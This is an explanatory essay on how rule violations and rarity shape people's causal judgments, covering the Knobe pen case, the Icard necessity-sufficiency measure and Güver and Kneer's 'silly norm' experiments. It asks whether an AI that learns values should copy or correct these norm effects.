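# Should AI value learning copy or correct the influence of norms on human causal judgment?

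## What is norm-sensitive causal judgment, and what choice does it pose for value learning?

Norm-sensitive causal judgment is the human habit of naming whichever contributing factor broke a rule or departed from what usually happens as the cause of an outcome. Psychologists and philosophers study it mostly with short stories, and one of the best known is from *Causal judgment and moral judgment* (Knobe and Fraser, 2008). A receptionist in a philosophy department keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but faculty members must buy their own. In practice both groups take pens, and the receptionist keeps emailing the faculty to remind them of the rule. One morning, an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen. Later that day, the receptionist needs to write down an important message but has no pens left.

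Hitchcock and Knobe (2009) report in *Cause and Norm* that each participant read the story and then rated one of two statements, either that Professor Smith caused the problem or that the administrative assistant did, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average rating was 5.2 for the professor and 2.8 for the assistant. If the two statements really drew the same response, a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries. McDonald's *Norms in Actual Causation* describes the study differently, with every respondent rating both statements. The difference matters a little because, on Hitchcock and Knobe's account, participants were not asked to choose between the two people, and those who rated the assistant still disagreed on average.

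Knobe and Fraser made pen-taking common in both groups to address a suggestion by the philosopher Julia Driver. She had proposed that people in such experiments might be responding to unusual behaviour rather than wrong behaviour, since someone who breaks a rule is often also doing something rare. In the pen case the professor does what professors there typically do, so rarity cannot explain why people single him out. Sytsma, Livengood and Rose (2012), in *Two types of typicality*, tested this further. They gave 151 people versions of the story that kept the rule but varied which group usually took pens, and this had no significant effect on the ratings. When they removed the rule and asked another 183 people, the ratings of the professor and the assistant no longer differed significantly, which is fairly direct evidence that the rule had caused the difference.

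A person's habits can also affect causal judgment. When Sytsma and colleagues described what each man usually did, rather than what his group did, participants were more inclined to call a man the cause if he habitually took pens. When one man habitually took pens and the other broke the rule, they were more inclined to name the habitual taker.

The original comparison is also confounded, because a professor and an assistant differ in more than what the rules let them do. In *Cause, ‘Cause’, and Norm*, Schwenkler and Sievers varied the rule while keeping the person the same. In one version of their modified story only faculty could use the pens, and in the other only assistants could. Agreement that Professor Smith caused the problem averaged 5.32 when the rule forbade him to use the pens and 3.70 when it allowed him to. The sample was small, since 55 of the 126 participants failed a comprehension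 check and were excluded, but the difference was in the same direction as in the original.

### The pen case as a causal model

A causal model is a set of variables together with equations that give each variable's dependence on the others. One uses it to compute what would happen under changes. For the pen case three variables are enough. Let C be 1 if the professor takes a pen and 0 if he does not, let A be the same for the assistant, and let E be 1 if the receptionist runs out. Then

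E = C and A, with C = 1 and A = 1.

This account simplifies the story slightly by assuming that the two pens were the last two and that nobody else came by during the day, which the text never quite establishes. Sytsma and colleagues consider the delay between morning and afternoon the vignette's most serious flaw, though their own findings about personal habits still held in a version without it.

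Now change one thing at a time. Set C to 0 and leave A at 1, and E becomes 0. Set A to 0 and leave C at 1, and E again becomes 0. Each act was necessary for the shortage and neither was enough without the other. There is also a stronger point. Exchange the letters C and A everywhere and the result is the same equation with the same values. So any definition of "cause" that takes in only the equation and the values has to return the same verdict on both people, whatever that verdict is. No such definition can yield agreement about the professor and disagreement about the assistant. Knobe, in *Person as Scientist, Person as Moralist*, makes the point informally: from a purely scientific standpoint the two actions bear "precisely the same relation" to the problem. To separate the two people one has to add information that the equation lacks, and here that information is the department's rule.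 (Some formal measures of causal strength do this by taking the normality of each factor as an input.)

Both acts in the pen case are *causally relevant factors*, meaning that each makes a difference to the outcome when other factors are suitably held fixed, whether or not anyone would call it the cause. The word "suitably" is needed for harder cases. Hitchcock and Knobe describe an assassin who poisons a drink while a backup stands by, ready to do it if the assassin fails. The victim would have died either way, so the death does not depend on the assassin as things stood. But it does depend on the assassin if we hold fixed the fact that the backup added no poison. Philosophers disagree about which facts we may hold fixed in cases like this. The pen case avoids that dispute because the shortage depended on each act as things stood.

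*Actual causation* is the relation people report when they claim that one particular event caused another, as in "Smith's taking a pen caused the shortage," rather than making a general claim such as "smoking causes cancer." *Causal selection* is the further step of singling out one or a few of the causally relevant factors as the cause and treating the rest as background. People explaining why a building burned down will mention the spark but hardly ever the oxygen, although the fire needed both. Philosophers have long known about selection but have mostly set it aside. Hitchcock and Knobe quote John Stuart Mill, who held that the real cause is the whole set of conditions and that, philosophically speaking, nobody has the right to call just one of them the cause.

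A *norm*, in this literature, is any standard that an event can meet or violate. Statistical norms concern what usually happens, so snow in July violates one in most of Europe. Prescriptive norms concern what ought to happen, and include moral principles, laws and house rules like the one about the pens. Functional norms concern how a thing is meant to work. A valve that sticks violates a functional norm but not a moral one, and it may not violate a statistical norm either, if most valves in its batch stick. One event can therefore satisfy one kind of norm and violate another, as Smith's act did by being common but forbidden. McDonald points out that even within a single kind, the answer can depend on the comparison group, because an event may be typical of one population and not of another.

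Whether the mind keeps these standards separate is an open empirical question. Hitchcock and Knobe propose that people combine statistical and prescriptive considerations into one overall sense of how normal an event is. Sytsma and colleagues doubt that statistical norms directly affect causal judgments about people, and suspect that these norms matter only through what they imply about responsibility.

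The *norm effect* is the change in people's causal judgments when a factor violates a norm but the outcome still depends on the factors in the same way. The drop from 5.32 to 3.70 in Schwenkler and Sievers' experiment is a clear example, because the man and the pens stayed the same and only the rule changed.

### Value learning and the word "cause"

Value learning means that an AI infers what people value from their choices, judgments or statements. This is useful because nobody has managed to write down everything people care about, but people show what they care about all the time when they prefer one outcome to another, complain, or excuse one person and demand an apology from someone else. The AI can look for a description of values that accounts for this behaviour and use that description to guide its actions.

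People care about who harmed whom as well as how much harm there is, so a measure of welfare and a way to predict it may not be enough for such a learner. If one patient dies of an infection and another dies because a nurse tampered with the drip, the loss is the same, but almost everyone thinks something further went wrong in the second case. Blame, compensation, apology and self-defence all depend on who harmed whom. On the usual account of blame, which Knobe questions, people first decide whether someone caused a bad outcome and whether they meant to, and only then whether to blame them. A learner that gets "cause" wrong will therefore get many of these judgments wrong too.

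Suppose the designers of an office assistant program tell it to avoid causing harm. The program fetches supplies for the administrative staff and is about to take one of the two pens left, as the rules permit. It correctly predicts that Professor Smith will take the other one and that the receptionist will miss an important message. Would taking the pen cause harm? Answering this requires a definition of "cause" as well as the causal model, and there are two broad ways to supply one.

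*Copying* means building the norm effects that people show into the AI's learned concepts of cause, harm and responsibility. A program that copied the 2008 participants would conclude that Smith causes the shortage and that its own act, like the human assistant's, does not. The instruction to avoid causing harm would then give it no reason to leave the pen where it is.

*Correcting* means treating some or all norm effects as errors and removing them from the learned concepts. In the equation, the shortage depends on the program's act exactly as much as on Smith's, so a fully corrected program would count both as causes. The instruction would then apply, and the program would have a reason to leave the pen or at least warn the receptionist.

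Copying and correcting can agree about who is at fault and what will happen. A corrected program need not blame the assistant. It can hold that two people caused the shortage but only one did anything wrong, because it uses the broken rule to judge fault but not causation. A program that copies the influence of norms still predicts the missed message and may have other reasons to prevent it, such as a general concern for the receptionist. But copying changes whether the act falls under the prohibition on causing harm. There are also intermediate positions, since correcting may remove only some norm effects. For example, a designer might let broken rules count towards causation but not mere rarity.

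Which option looks sensible depends partly on what the norm effect is, and there are three main views of that. On the bias view, the concept of cause is descriptive and norm effects are errors that typically come from the wish to blame someone. On the normative concept view, norms are part of what people mean by "cause", so the participants who singled out Smith applied the concept correctly. On the pragmatic view, all causally relevant factors are equally causes, and norms affect only which of them it is useful to mention.

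### Three questions that are easy to run together

One question, about language and psychology, is what people mean by "cause". The pen experiments bear on it, though less directly than it might seem. Schwenkler and Sievers also asked their participants whether Professor Smith took a pen from the receptionist's desk. Their version of the story left readers to infer this, and taking something is a way of making something happen. Agreement averaged 5.82 when the rule forbade him to take one and 5.97 when the rule allowed it, which was not a significant difference. They suspect that norms may affect how speakers use the word "cause" to link a person to a bad outcome, more than they affect causal thinking in general. They concede that the comparison is uneven, because the shortage needed two people and taking a pen needs only one. Still, the result is a reason not to base a whole theory of human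 causal thought on how people use the word "cause".

Causation itself may not involve norms even if people's concept of it does, and McDonald thinks philosophers have moved much too quickly from a claim about the concept to a claim about the world. McDonald proposes that causation always holds relative to a background set of possibilities. If the professor still takes his pen in the possibilities being considered, the assistant's act is a cause of the shortage, because there would have been no shortage had the assistant not taken one. If the professor instead follows the rule, a pen is left whatever the assistant does, so the assistant's act is not a cause relative to that background. Norms lead people to attend to the second comparison, but on this view both relations hold independently of the department's rules and of what anyone thinks about them.

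A third question is which concept of causation an AI should use when it acts, and answers to the other two do not settle it. Hitchcock and Knobe observe that a causal model is enough to predict what will happen and to work out the results of an intervention, without judging which factor was the actual cause. The office program could plan its day using E = C and A without determining who caused what. It needs to make that judgment only because the people who instruct it use the word "cause" and care about what it picks out. Two designers could therefore agree that the ordinary concept is norm-laden and that causation itself is not, and still build different machines. One might copy the influence of norms, on the grounds that an instruction should mean what the people who gave it meant. The other might correct for that influence, on the grounds that a program that predicts its act will leave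 the receptionist without a pen should not ignore that fact because of a rule about stationery.

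## What patterns do norms produce in causal judgment?

How a norm violation affects causal judgment depends on how the factors combine. In the pen case, where the shortage required both acts, people rated the norm-violating act as more of a cause. When either of two factors would have been enough for the outcome, people instead rate the norm-violating factor as less of a cause. A system that copies these judgments would therefore have to track how the factors combine as well as which of them violated a norm.

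### Inflation and deflation

Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, call the first pattern *abnormal inflation* and the second *abnormal deflation*. In one of their stories, Billy and Suzy enter a room at the same time and a motion detector goes off. Suzy is supposed to be there. Billy is also supposed to be there in some versions, but in others he is specifically not supposed to be there. The detector also varies between versions, with some requiring two people to set it off and others only one. The other three stories are about a bridge collapse, information deleted from a network and a car that needs starting. Each participant read one version of one story and rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that Billy caused the outcome.

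A second experiment used new stories in which the factor was unlikely rather than forbidden. After excluding people who failed comprehension checks, Icard and colleagues analysed 426 responses in the first experiment and 370 in the second. The average ratings were:

| Kind of norm | What the outcome required | Factor violated the norm | Factor conformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | Both factors | 5.61 | 3.37 |
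| Prescriptive | Either factor | 3.25 | 4.18 |
| Statistical | Both factors | 5.58 | 4.58 |
| Statistical | Either factor | 3.89 | 4.67 |

All four differences were statistically significant. Deflation is the more telling result, because many theories predict inflation, whereas Icard and colleagues derived deflation from a formula before they looked for it and knew of no earlier work that had considered it. Inflation was smaller in the car story, the only rule-breaking story with a good outcome. Icard and colleagues suggest that people may be reluctant to give a wrongdoer credit for something good, which would be a separate effect from the one they were studying.

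### The necessity-sufficiency measure

The formula rests on a hypothesis about how people make these judgments. On this account, someone judging whether the professor caused the pen shortage imagines a few possibilities and runs a check on each. If they imagine that he took no pen, they keep the assistant's act as it was and ask whether the shortage disappears, which tests necessity. If they imagine that he did take a pen, they imagine afresh what the assistant does and ask whether the shortage still happens, which tests sufficiency. A passed check counts as 1, a failed one as 0, and the judgment is the average.

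With many imagined possibilities the average settles at

strength of C = P(C = 0) × N + P(C = 1) × S.

N is the probability that the outcome does not occur when C is absent and the other factor stays as it actually was. S is the probability that the outcome occurs when C is present and the other factor is left to vary. P(C = 1) is the probability that a person imagines C happening, and P(C = 0) is the probability that they imagine it not happening. Icard and colleagues assume that people imagine an event more readily the more common and the more proper it is, so these probabilities reflect norms and not just how common C is. Someone who knows that professors often take pens may still tend to imagine this one leaving the pens alone, because that is what he should have done.

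Let A be the other factor. If the outcome needs both, then removing C always prevents it, so N = 1. Having C in place is enough only when A also happens, so S = P(A = 1). The formula becomes

strength of C = 1 − P(C = 1) + P(C = 1) × P(A = 1).

If either factor alone is enough to produce the outcome, A still produces it when C is removed, so N = 0. C also guarantees the outcome by itself, so S = 1, and the strength of C is P(C = 1).

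This example assigns a sampling probability of 0.1 to an act that violates a norm and 0.9 to an act that conforms. These values do not come from an experiment and only illustrate how the formula behaves.

| Act being rated | Other act | Both needed | Either enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violates | Conforms | 0.99 | 0.1 |
| Conforms | Violates | 0.19 | 0.9 |
| Conforms | Conforms | 0.91 | 0.9 |
| Violates | Violates | 0.91 | 0.1 |

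The first two rows show the two people in a case like the pen case. The rule-breaker scores 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 and the rule-follower scores 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. If taking one pen had been enough to cause the problem, the rule-breaker would score 0.1 and the rule-follower 0.9. This is because people mostly imagine the forbidden act not happening, so they mostly check whether it was necessary. It was necessary if the outcome needed both acts, but not if the other act would have been enough.

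The formula predicts the directions of the effects correctly but their sizes less well. Lowering P(C = 1) from 0.9 to 0.1 reduces C's strength by 0.8 when either factor is enough, but raises it by only 0.8 × (1 − P(A = 1)) when both are needed. Deflation should therefore never be smaller than inflation, whatever the probabilities. In the rule-breaking experiment, however, inflation was 2.24 points and deflation was 0.93. Icard and colleagues describe their predictions as qualitative, and ratings on a seven-point scale need not rise in proportion to the measure. Still, a program that simply used the formula would overstate deflation relative to inflation. The experiments also did not test whether people actually sample possibilities in this way.

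### How one person's violation changes another's rating

When one person violates a norm, people also rate the other person involved as less of a cause. Kominsky, Phillips and colleagues showed this over four experiments in *Causal superseding* (2015), and Icard and colleagues describe two of the designs. In the motion-detector story, participants rated Suzy as less of a cause when Billy was not supposed to be in the room, although she had done the same thing. In the other design, Alex wins a game only if a coin lands heads and two dice total more than some number. He gets heads and rolls a 12. Participants were less inclined to say he won because of the coin flip when he needed more than 11 than when he needed more than 2.

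In both designs, superseding disappeared when either factor alone was enough. In the illustrative numbers, a rule-follower's score drops from 0.91 to 0.19 if the other person breaks a rule when both acts are needed, but stays at 0.9 when either is enough. In an earlier conference paper, *Causal supersession* (2014), Kominsky and colleagues also found superseding when the outcome was neutral, so it does not depend on the outcome being harmful.

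The manuscript of *Causal superseding* argues that people don't have a fixed amount of causation to divide, so they can judge Billy to be more of a cause without judging Suzy to be less of one. It cites experiments in which several factors were each necessary for an outcome and participants judged each of them fully responsible.

The formula also predicts that breaking a rule raises a person's score more when the other person broke one too. In the illustration, the increase is 0.72 if the other person also broke a rule (from 0.19 to 0.91), but only 0.08 if the other person behaved properly (from 0.91 to 0.99). Gill, Kominsky and colleagues tested this prediction in *An interaction effect of norm violations on causal judgment* (2022) and found further evidence that norm violations don't change ratings by a fixed amount. They gave 1,000 people one of five stories about Sam and Brook. In one,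 Sam and Brook take a library's last two copies of a new book. Depending on the version, one, both or neither of them slips a copy into a bag because late fees bar them from borrowing. Participants rated whether Sam caused the library to run out of copies. Sam's wrongdoing raised his rating by 2.75 points when Brook had also done wrong and by 2.30 when Brook had not. Brook's wrongdoing lowered Sam's rating by 0.88 when Sam had behaved properly and by 0.43 when he had not.

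Sam's wrongdoing makes people see him as more of a cause and Brook as less of one. When Brook has also done wrong, Sam's gain is larger but Brook's loss is smaller. So people aren't dividing a fixed amount of causation between the two, because then Brook would lose whatever Sam gained.

A second experiment, with 3,000 participants, tested functional norms. One story described a machine that buzzes when two wires touch a battery, and the other described an alien with two organs that might not work properly. Participants rated a faulty part 1.55 points higher than a working one when the other part was also faulty, and 0.98 points higher when the other part worked. This interaction between the two parts' norms therefore appears with parts as well as people, though it is small compared with inflation itself. Two rival formal models predict the interaction only for certain probabilities.

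The interaction may not extend to rarity. Gill and colleagues found no interaction when they reanalysed an experiment by Morris and colleagues, which showed people urns of coloured balls so that they could work out how likely each event was. Statistical norms may work differently here, or people may treat urns as a maths puzzle and set aside their ordinary way of thinking about causes. Rarity has a weaker effect in stories, so a direct test with stories would need a very large sample.

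### Judgments about outcomes that have not happened yet

In nearly all of these studies, the outcome has already happened. The office program described earlier has to decide beforehand whether taking a pen would cause harm, so it matters whether norms also affect judgments about the future.

Norms affect people's judgments about what will cause a future outcome, at least in four video experiments that Henne, O'Neill and colleagues (2021) report in *Norms Affect Prospective Causal Judgments*. In the first, 275 people watched short films in which two balls collide and one heads towards a forked tube and a goal, while a paddle either moves or stays still. Before each film, participants learned a norm, such as that the balls were not supposed to collide. The film stopped before the ball reached the goal, and participants chose from a list what would cause it to get there. They chose a factor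 more often when it violated the norm, with odds ratios of about 14, 9 and 2.7 in the three films (a ratio of 1 would mean no effect).

In the film with the weakest effect, more participants chose the paddle's movement than the collision even when the collision was not supposed to happen. Henne and colleagues suspected that the paddle stood out because it so rarely moved, and in the second experiment they added a film in which it moved again. The overall effect remained but still varied between films, and the third experiment suggested that people also favoured the most recent event. In the fourth, varying how much the objects seemed like agents did not change the effect of the norms.

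### Where the patterns are unsettled

*Norms moderate causal judgments in cases of double prevention* (O'Neill, Henne and colleagues, 2025) tested a harder kind of case. Mike knocks a bottle, Jack is about to catch it, and Peter pushes Jack out of the way, so the bottle spills. The spill depended on both Mike and Peter, but people usually call Mike more of a cause. If people judge by imagining alternatives, Peter's rating should depend on how normal it would have been for Jack to catch the bottle, since the push matters only if Jack would otherwise have caught it. The study had 626 participants and used a scale from 0 to 1. Mike scored 0.80 and Peter 0.53 when the catch would have been very difficult. When Jack was a skilled juggler with the bottle in easy reach, Mike scored 0.69 and Peter 0.60.

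The evidence for that narrowing was strong, but the follow-up results were more mixed. About 2,000 people read one of five new stories, including one in which a barista secretly serves decaf to a tired office worker. When the worker drinks coffee every day, participants tended to rate the barista's switch as more of a cause of his tiredness than the paperwork that usually tires him. Four of the five stories showed a clear reversal of this kind. When the potential preventer was abnormal, results varied between stories, and in one story participants still strongly favoured the person or event that had blocked the preventer. Overall, the evidence for the predicted difference was only moderate, despite the large sample.

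O'Neill and colleagues think that people may have found some events more normal in some stories than in others, and the formula fits well if each story gets its own probabilities. But they acknowledge that this adds many free parameters and probably makes the fit look better than it is. In the bottle story, the fitted probability of imagining Peter's deliberate push is 0.60 and that of imagining Mike's everyday knock is 0.40, although the theory would predict the reverse.

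Young children's causal judgments differ from adults'. In *Does normality influence children's causal selections?* (2025), Ozdemir and Walker showed 5- to 7-year-olds music boxes powered by spinning stars, some of which worked more reliably than others. Some boxes played only if both stars spun, while others needed only one. One failed star was therefore enough to silence the first kind, but both had to fail to silence the second. When the result, whether music or silence, depended on both stars behaving as they did, 78% of adults explained it by the less expected event. When either star's behaviour was enough, 79% chose the more expected event. Of the 32 children, 31 chose the more expected event regardless of how the box worked, and 30 of 32 did so in a second experiment. A third experiment used fans that pushed balls towards a goal, so that children could see how the causes worked. In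 that experiment, 43% of children chose the less expected event when both were needed, which is no different from chance, but only 6% did when either was enough. Across the experiments, over half of the children first answered "both", and the experimenters had to press them to choose one.

Ozdemir and Walker contrast this with an earlier study by Samland and colleagues, who told 5-year-olds a version of the pen story with a bear and a hedgehog. The children named the hedgehog, who had broken the rule, as the cause, even when he did not know the rule. So children may respond to broken rules at an earlier age than they respond to rarity as adults do.

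Norms may also have no effect on causal judgment in some cases. In *What Explains Causal Selection?*, Woodward considers a case in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. It seems to make no difference who throws rocks more often or who had permission. He cites experiments, unpublished when he wrote, in which people rated the first object at the top of the scale and the second at zero, regardless of how common each event was. If this result holds up, a program that copied people would have to work out which factors were causally relevant before it let norms affect their ratings.

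### Why it matters that rare events behave like forbidden ones

The wish to blame does not obviously explain all norm effects, because some appear when there is nobody to blame, as when a pair of dice comes up 12. Rare events and faulty parts also produce inflation and superseding, and rare events produce deflation. Deflation is hard for a blame-based account to explain even when someone does misbehave, because the person who did wrong gets the lower rating. Icard and colleagues prefer a single explanation in which people combine rarity and wrongness into one sense of what is normal.

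That argument relies partly on simplicity, but similar patterns can have different origins. In the pen experiments, Sytsma and colleagues found no significant effect of what a group typically does. People also do not weight the two kinds of norm equally when they conflict. Icard and colleagues describe a study by Roxborough and Cumby in which assistants were allowed to take pens but never did, while professors were forbidden to take them but always did. Participants still tended to say that the professor caused the problem and the assistant did not.

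Blame may also play some part, given the sizes of the effects. In Icard and colleagues' experiments, inflation was 2.24 points for forbidden acts and 1.00 for rare events. Similarly, the effects Gill and colleagues report add up to a rating for Sam about 1.9 points higher when he and Brook both broke a rule than when neither did, whereas a machine or alien part scored almost the same whether both parts were faulty or both worked. The illustrative formula gives 0.91 in all of these cases. Something seems to raise the ratings of wrongdoers in particular, and blame is an obvious candidate, though the two experiments also used different stories and question wordings. But blame should also have raised Billy's rating when one person was enough to set off the detector, making deflation weaker for forbidden acts than for rare events. Deflation was slightly stronger for forbidden acts, at 0.93 points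 against 0.78. Blame might therefore account for part of the inflation, but it would not explain why the effect reverses.

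## Are norm effects errors in a descriptive judgment?

The bias view holds that norm effects are errors. On this view, whether one event caused another depends only on what happened and on how the outcome depended on it, so breaking a rule is irrelevant to causation if it changes neither. People's causal judgments shift even in such cases, which the view counts as an error. A designer who accepted this would correct for norm effects, since there is little point in teaching an AI to repeat mistakes.

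The conclusion follows almost directly from the opening premise, but defenders of the normative concept view deny that premise, so the pen case can't decide between the two views. The claim that people's judgments shift is also less certain than it seems. The experiments show that people give different answers to questions containing the word "cause", but people may still have the same belief about what produced the outcome.

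### Blame first, causation afterwards

The bias view also needs an account of where the error comes from. The best known is psychologist Mark Alicke's *culpable control model*. Alicke thinks that people often assign blame before they judge causation and intention, reversing the usual order. In his model, when someone breaks a rule, observers unconsciously want to blame that person, so they exaggerate the person's causal contribution or bad intentions to justify the blame. He and his colleagues trace the distortion to a "desire to praise or denigrate those whose actions we applaud or deride".

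Danks, Rose and Machery, in *Demoralizing causation*, point out that on this model people first make a causal judgment that involves no norms, and adjust it only when there is something to blame or praise. The model therefore explains, at most, the effect of prescriptive norms.

In Alicke's 1992 experiment, a driver speeds home and collides with another car. In one version he is hurrying to hide an anniversary present for his parents, and in the other to hide a vial of cocaine from them. Participants rated the driver with the cocaine as more of a cause, although his reason for speeding made no difference to the crash. But Güver and Kneer (2025) explain in *Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias* that Justin Sytsma later ran several replications and found that people also think the man with the cocaine is a worse driver. Driving ability bears on who is responsible for a crash, so participants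 might have been drawing a reasonable inference. Sytsma also found that norm violations had only a marginal direct effect on causal ratings once he controlled for what the agent knew and wanted.

David Rose drew a much more sweeping conclusion in a 2017 paper on folk intuitions of actual causation. He made a debunking argument, which tries to discredit a belief by showing that the process behind it is a poor guide to the truth. If people call Professor Smith the cause because they want to blame him, their judgment is weak evidence that he was. Rose concluded that the ordinary notion of causation is too unstable and confused to contribute to a theory of causation, and that "folk intuitions deserve to be rejected" in disputes about it. Güver and Kneer have some sympathy with this view but claim only that biasing factors easily influence people's causal judgments.

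The more modest claim seems easier to defend, because a debunking argument discredits only what the bad process produced. A wish to blame might explain why people rated Smith so much higher than the assistant as a cause, but not why they look for the cause among people who took pens rather than people who walked past the desk. An AI designer persuaded by Rose would discard ordinary causal judgments altogether, whereas one persuaded by Güver and Kneer would look for the specific influences that distort them.

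### Silly norms

Güver and Kneer looked for norm effects that even a defender of the normative concept view would have to call mistakes. In their introductory example, Mark is rollerblading on a footpath behind Lauren when a cat jumps out and startles her. She steps into his path and they collide. When asked what caused the accident, people overwhelmingly name the cat. But if a rule forbids Mark to rollerblade there, most people name Mark.

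That rule plausibly exists to prevent collisions. A rule requiring rollerbladers to wear helmets is also sensible, but it protects the person wearing the helmet, so breaking it has nothing to do with Lauren's injury. Güver and Kneer call such a norm *nonpertinent*. They call a norm *silly* if it has no apparent justification, such as a rule that people may rollerblade on the path unless they are wearing a grey shirt.

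The five experiments, all preregistered, used three other stories and had 2,688 participants after exclusions. In the first story, Mark is smoking at a music festival when Lauren, who runs the special effects, launches coloured powder over the crowd. Neither she nor the crowd knows that the powder is combustible. Mark's cigarette ignites it, and several people are injured. One version mentions no rule. In the others, the festival forbids smoking (pertinent), forbids going topless while Mark wears only his underwear (nonpertinent), or asks everyone to wear a green cap for a world record attempt, and Mark agrees to wear one but doesn't (silly).

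In the second story, sparks from a construction site ignite rubbish bags that Mark left outside his building. Depending on the version, the city forbids leaving things there, the city requires blue bags and his are grey, or the building requires tenants to tie their bags with a sailor's knot. In the third, a wild boar frightens a hiker, who tumbles down a hill into the path of a bullet Mark has just fired at a shooting range. Depending on the version, the range is closed, it requires gloves and glasses that he isn't wearing, or it bans food and he has sneaked in some crisps.

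Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that Mark caused the injuries. The table gives the difference in ratings between each rule-breaking version and the version with no rule, in standard deviations (Cohen's d). Researchers conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Story and design | Pertinent | Nonpertinent | Silly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Festival, one version per person | 1.01 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
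| Festival, two versions side by side | 0.70 | 0.09 | −0.04 |
| Rubbish bags, one version per person | 1.85 | 1.08 | 0.89 |
| Rubbish bags, two versions side by side | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Rubbish bags, foreseeability rated before the outcome | 1.25 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Rubbish bags, foreseeability rated after the outcome | 1.58 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Shooting range, foreseeability rated before the outcome | 1.67 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
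| Shooting range, foreseeability rated after the outcome | 1.38 | 0.71 | 0.76 |

When each person read only one version, people rated Mark as more of a cause in every story if he had broken a rule, even a rule about caps or knots. They also blamed him more. The silly norm had a smaller effect than the pertinent one, but an effect of 0.45 to 0.89 is still large for violations as trivial as a missing cap, a badly tied bag or a packet of crisps.

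Güver and Kneer then checked whether participants were making the kind of inference Sytsma had found in the speeding case. People might have thought that a man who ignores small rules knew the injuries would happen, or wanted them to. But in the festival story, ratings of Mark's knowledge and desire were low throughout and did not differ significantly between the versions. In the rubbish story, the silly and nonpertinent norms didn't significantly change these ratings either.

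A better candidate for accidents is negligence, which depends on whether Mark could reasonably have foreseen the injuries. Participants who knew the outcome rated it as more foreseeable if Mark had broken a nonpertinent or silly rule (differences of 0.28 to 0.53). Other participants rated foreseeability before learning about the accident, and these rules made no significant difference to their ratings. Yet after learning the outcome, the same participants rated the rule-breaking Mark as more of a cause. Foreseeability can therefore explain the effect of silly norms only if one relies on judgments distorted by hindsight. It might explain part of the effect of pertinent norms. In the shooting story, the closed range raised foreseeability ratings by 0.50 before participants knew the outcome, compared with 1.67 for causation ratings.

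### What the silly norms threaten

These results are hard to reconcile with the view that norm effects are a sensible use of relevant norms. Sytsma, who argues that "cause" means something close to "responsible", holds that the norm-violating action must be connected to the outcome. Courts similarly treat violations of unrelated rules as legally irrelevant. So one can call the silly norm effect an error without assuming that causation is purely descriptive.

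The results also challenge the account by Icard and colleagues, in which people imagine a forbidden act not happening and check whether the outcome disappears. If Mark had worn the green cap, the powder would still have exploded. Their formula depends on how readily people imagine Mark not smoking, and a rule about caps gives them no reason to imagine that.

A defender of this account could reply that Mark could have obeyed the shooting range's rule, which forbids shooting without gloves and glasses, either by putting them on or by not shooting. If people imagine him not shooting, the injury disappears, and the formula predicts a higher rating after all. This reply works less well for the cap, because the festival asked people to wear one but did not make it a condition of smoking or even of attending. Güver and Kneer call their evidence against such accounts preliminary because they did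 not ask participants whether the accident would have been less likely if Mark had obeyed the rule.

Someone who ties causation to responsibility could look for another hidden inference. The man without the cap also broke his word and spoiled the record attempt, so readers might have decided that he was inconsiderate or generally careless. Questions about knowledge, desire and foreseeability might not detect that. In an earlier paper, *Causation, Foreseeability, and Norms* (2023), Güver and Kneer accept that other inferences remain to be tested, though they think the burden of proof is now on their opponents.

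The side-by-side experiments make that burden harder to meet. Participants read the version with no rule and a version with a broken rule on the same page, then rated both men. When the broken rule was silly, more than 80% in the festival story and 78% in the rubbish story gave the two men identical causal ratings. If they had thought that skipping the cap revealed something relevant about Mark, they could have given him a different rating. Most apparently saw no reason to treat the cases differently, which suggests that the effect in the other experiments was an error by the participants' own standards.

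This isn't quite conclusive. People who see two nearly identical stories together can tell which detail interests the experimenter, and some may have matched their ratings to be consistent. The version with no rule also always came first. But the format cannot have led everyone to give identical answers, because most participants still rated the two men differently when the rule was relevant.

### Why ordinary norm effects are harder to call errors

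The pertinent norms are the ones that resemble the pen case, and here the bias view does less well. The effect shrank when people compared the two versions, but it remained at 0.70 and 0.79. Only about a third of participants in the festival story and 42% in the rubbish story gave the two men identical causal ratings. (The two kinds of effect size also appear to use different measures of spread, so one should not read too much into the exact reduction.)

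Güver and Kneer suggest that some of the original effect was bias and that the rest may not be. They add that one could still defend the bias view by arguing that some biases survive reflection. For example, Kahneman and Tversky found that people's choices between risky options depended on whether the description mentioned lives saved or lives lost, and that the different answers still appealed to people after they had seen the inconsistency.

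The comparison with framing is limited. In the framing case, there is a separate reason to call the choices inconsistent, since the two descriptions have the same outcomes. The two versions of the smoking case differ in whether Mark was allowed to smoke, and the dispute is about whether that difference matters to causation. Calling the remaining effect a stubborn bias therefore assumes that the concept of cause is descriptive. If an effect's disappearance on reflection counts as evidence of bias, its survival should count at least a little against bias.

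There is also statistical evidence that blame is involved. Güver and Kneer pooled the data from the festival and rubbish stories in which each person read one version, and included blame in the analysis. The effect of each kind of norm on causal ratings then fell to nearly nothing. For silly norms, the estimate dropped from 0.42 to 0.05. The culpable control model predicts this, but we would also expect it if people blamed Mark more because they thought he was more of a cause. Participants gave both ratings in one sitting, so the analysis cannot determine which judgment came first. It does show that the ratings are correlated, which is compatible with several views.

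### Changing the task

If norms distort causal thinking itself, the distortion should also appear when people learn about causes from evidence. Danks and colleagues tested this in two experiments with 63 and 48 students. In the first, Jones wants to destroy his neighbour's rare orchids because they could lead to a cure for cancer. He steals a bottle labelled "poison" and injects its contents into a greenhouse hose, without knowing that it might contain fertiliser or water. Participants then saw 48 plants one at a time, learning whether the liquid had reached each plant and what had happened to it. They rated the liquid's effect from −100 to +100. Each participant also did a matching task with a morally neutral story about whether a plant causes a rash.

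The pattern of cases strongly affected the ratings, but the moral content of the story had no detectable effect in either experiment. Participants in the first experiment gave Jones an average blame rating of 7.87 out of 9, so approval of him does not explain the result. The experiments were fairly small, with an 80% and a 68% chance of detecting a small effect, so they could have missed one, but they make a large effect unlikely.

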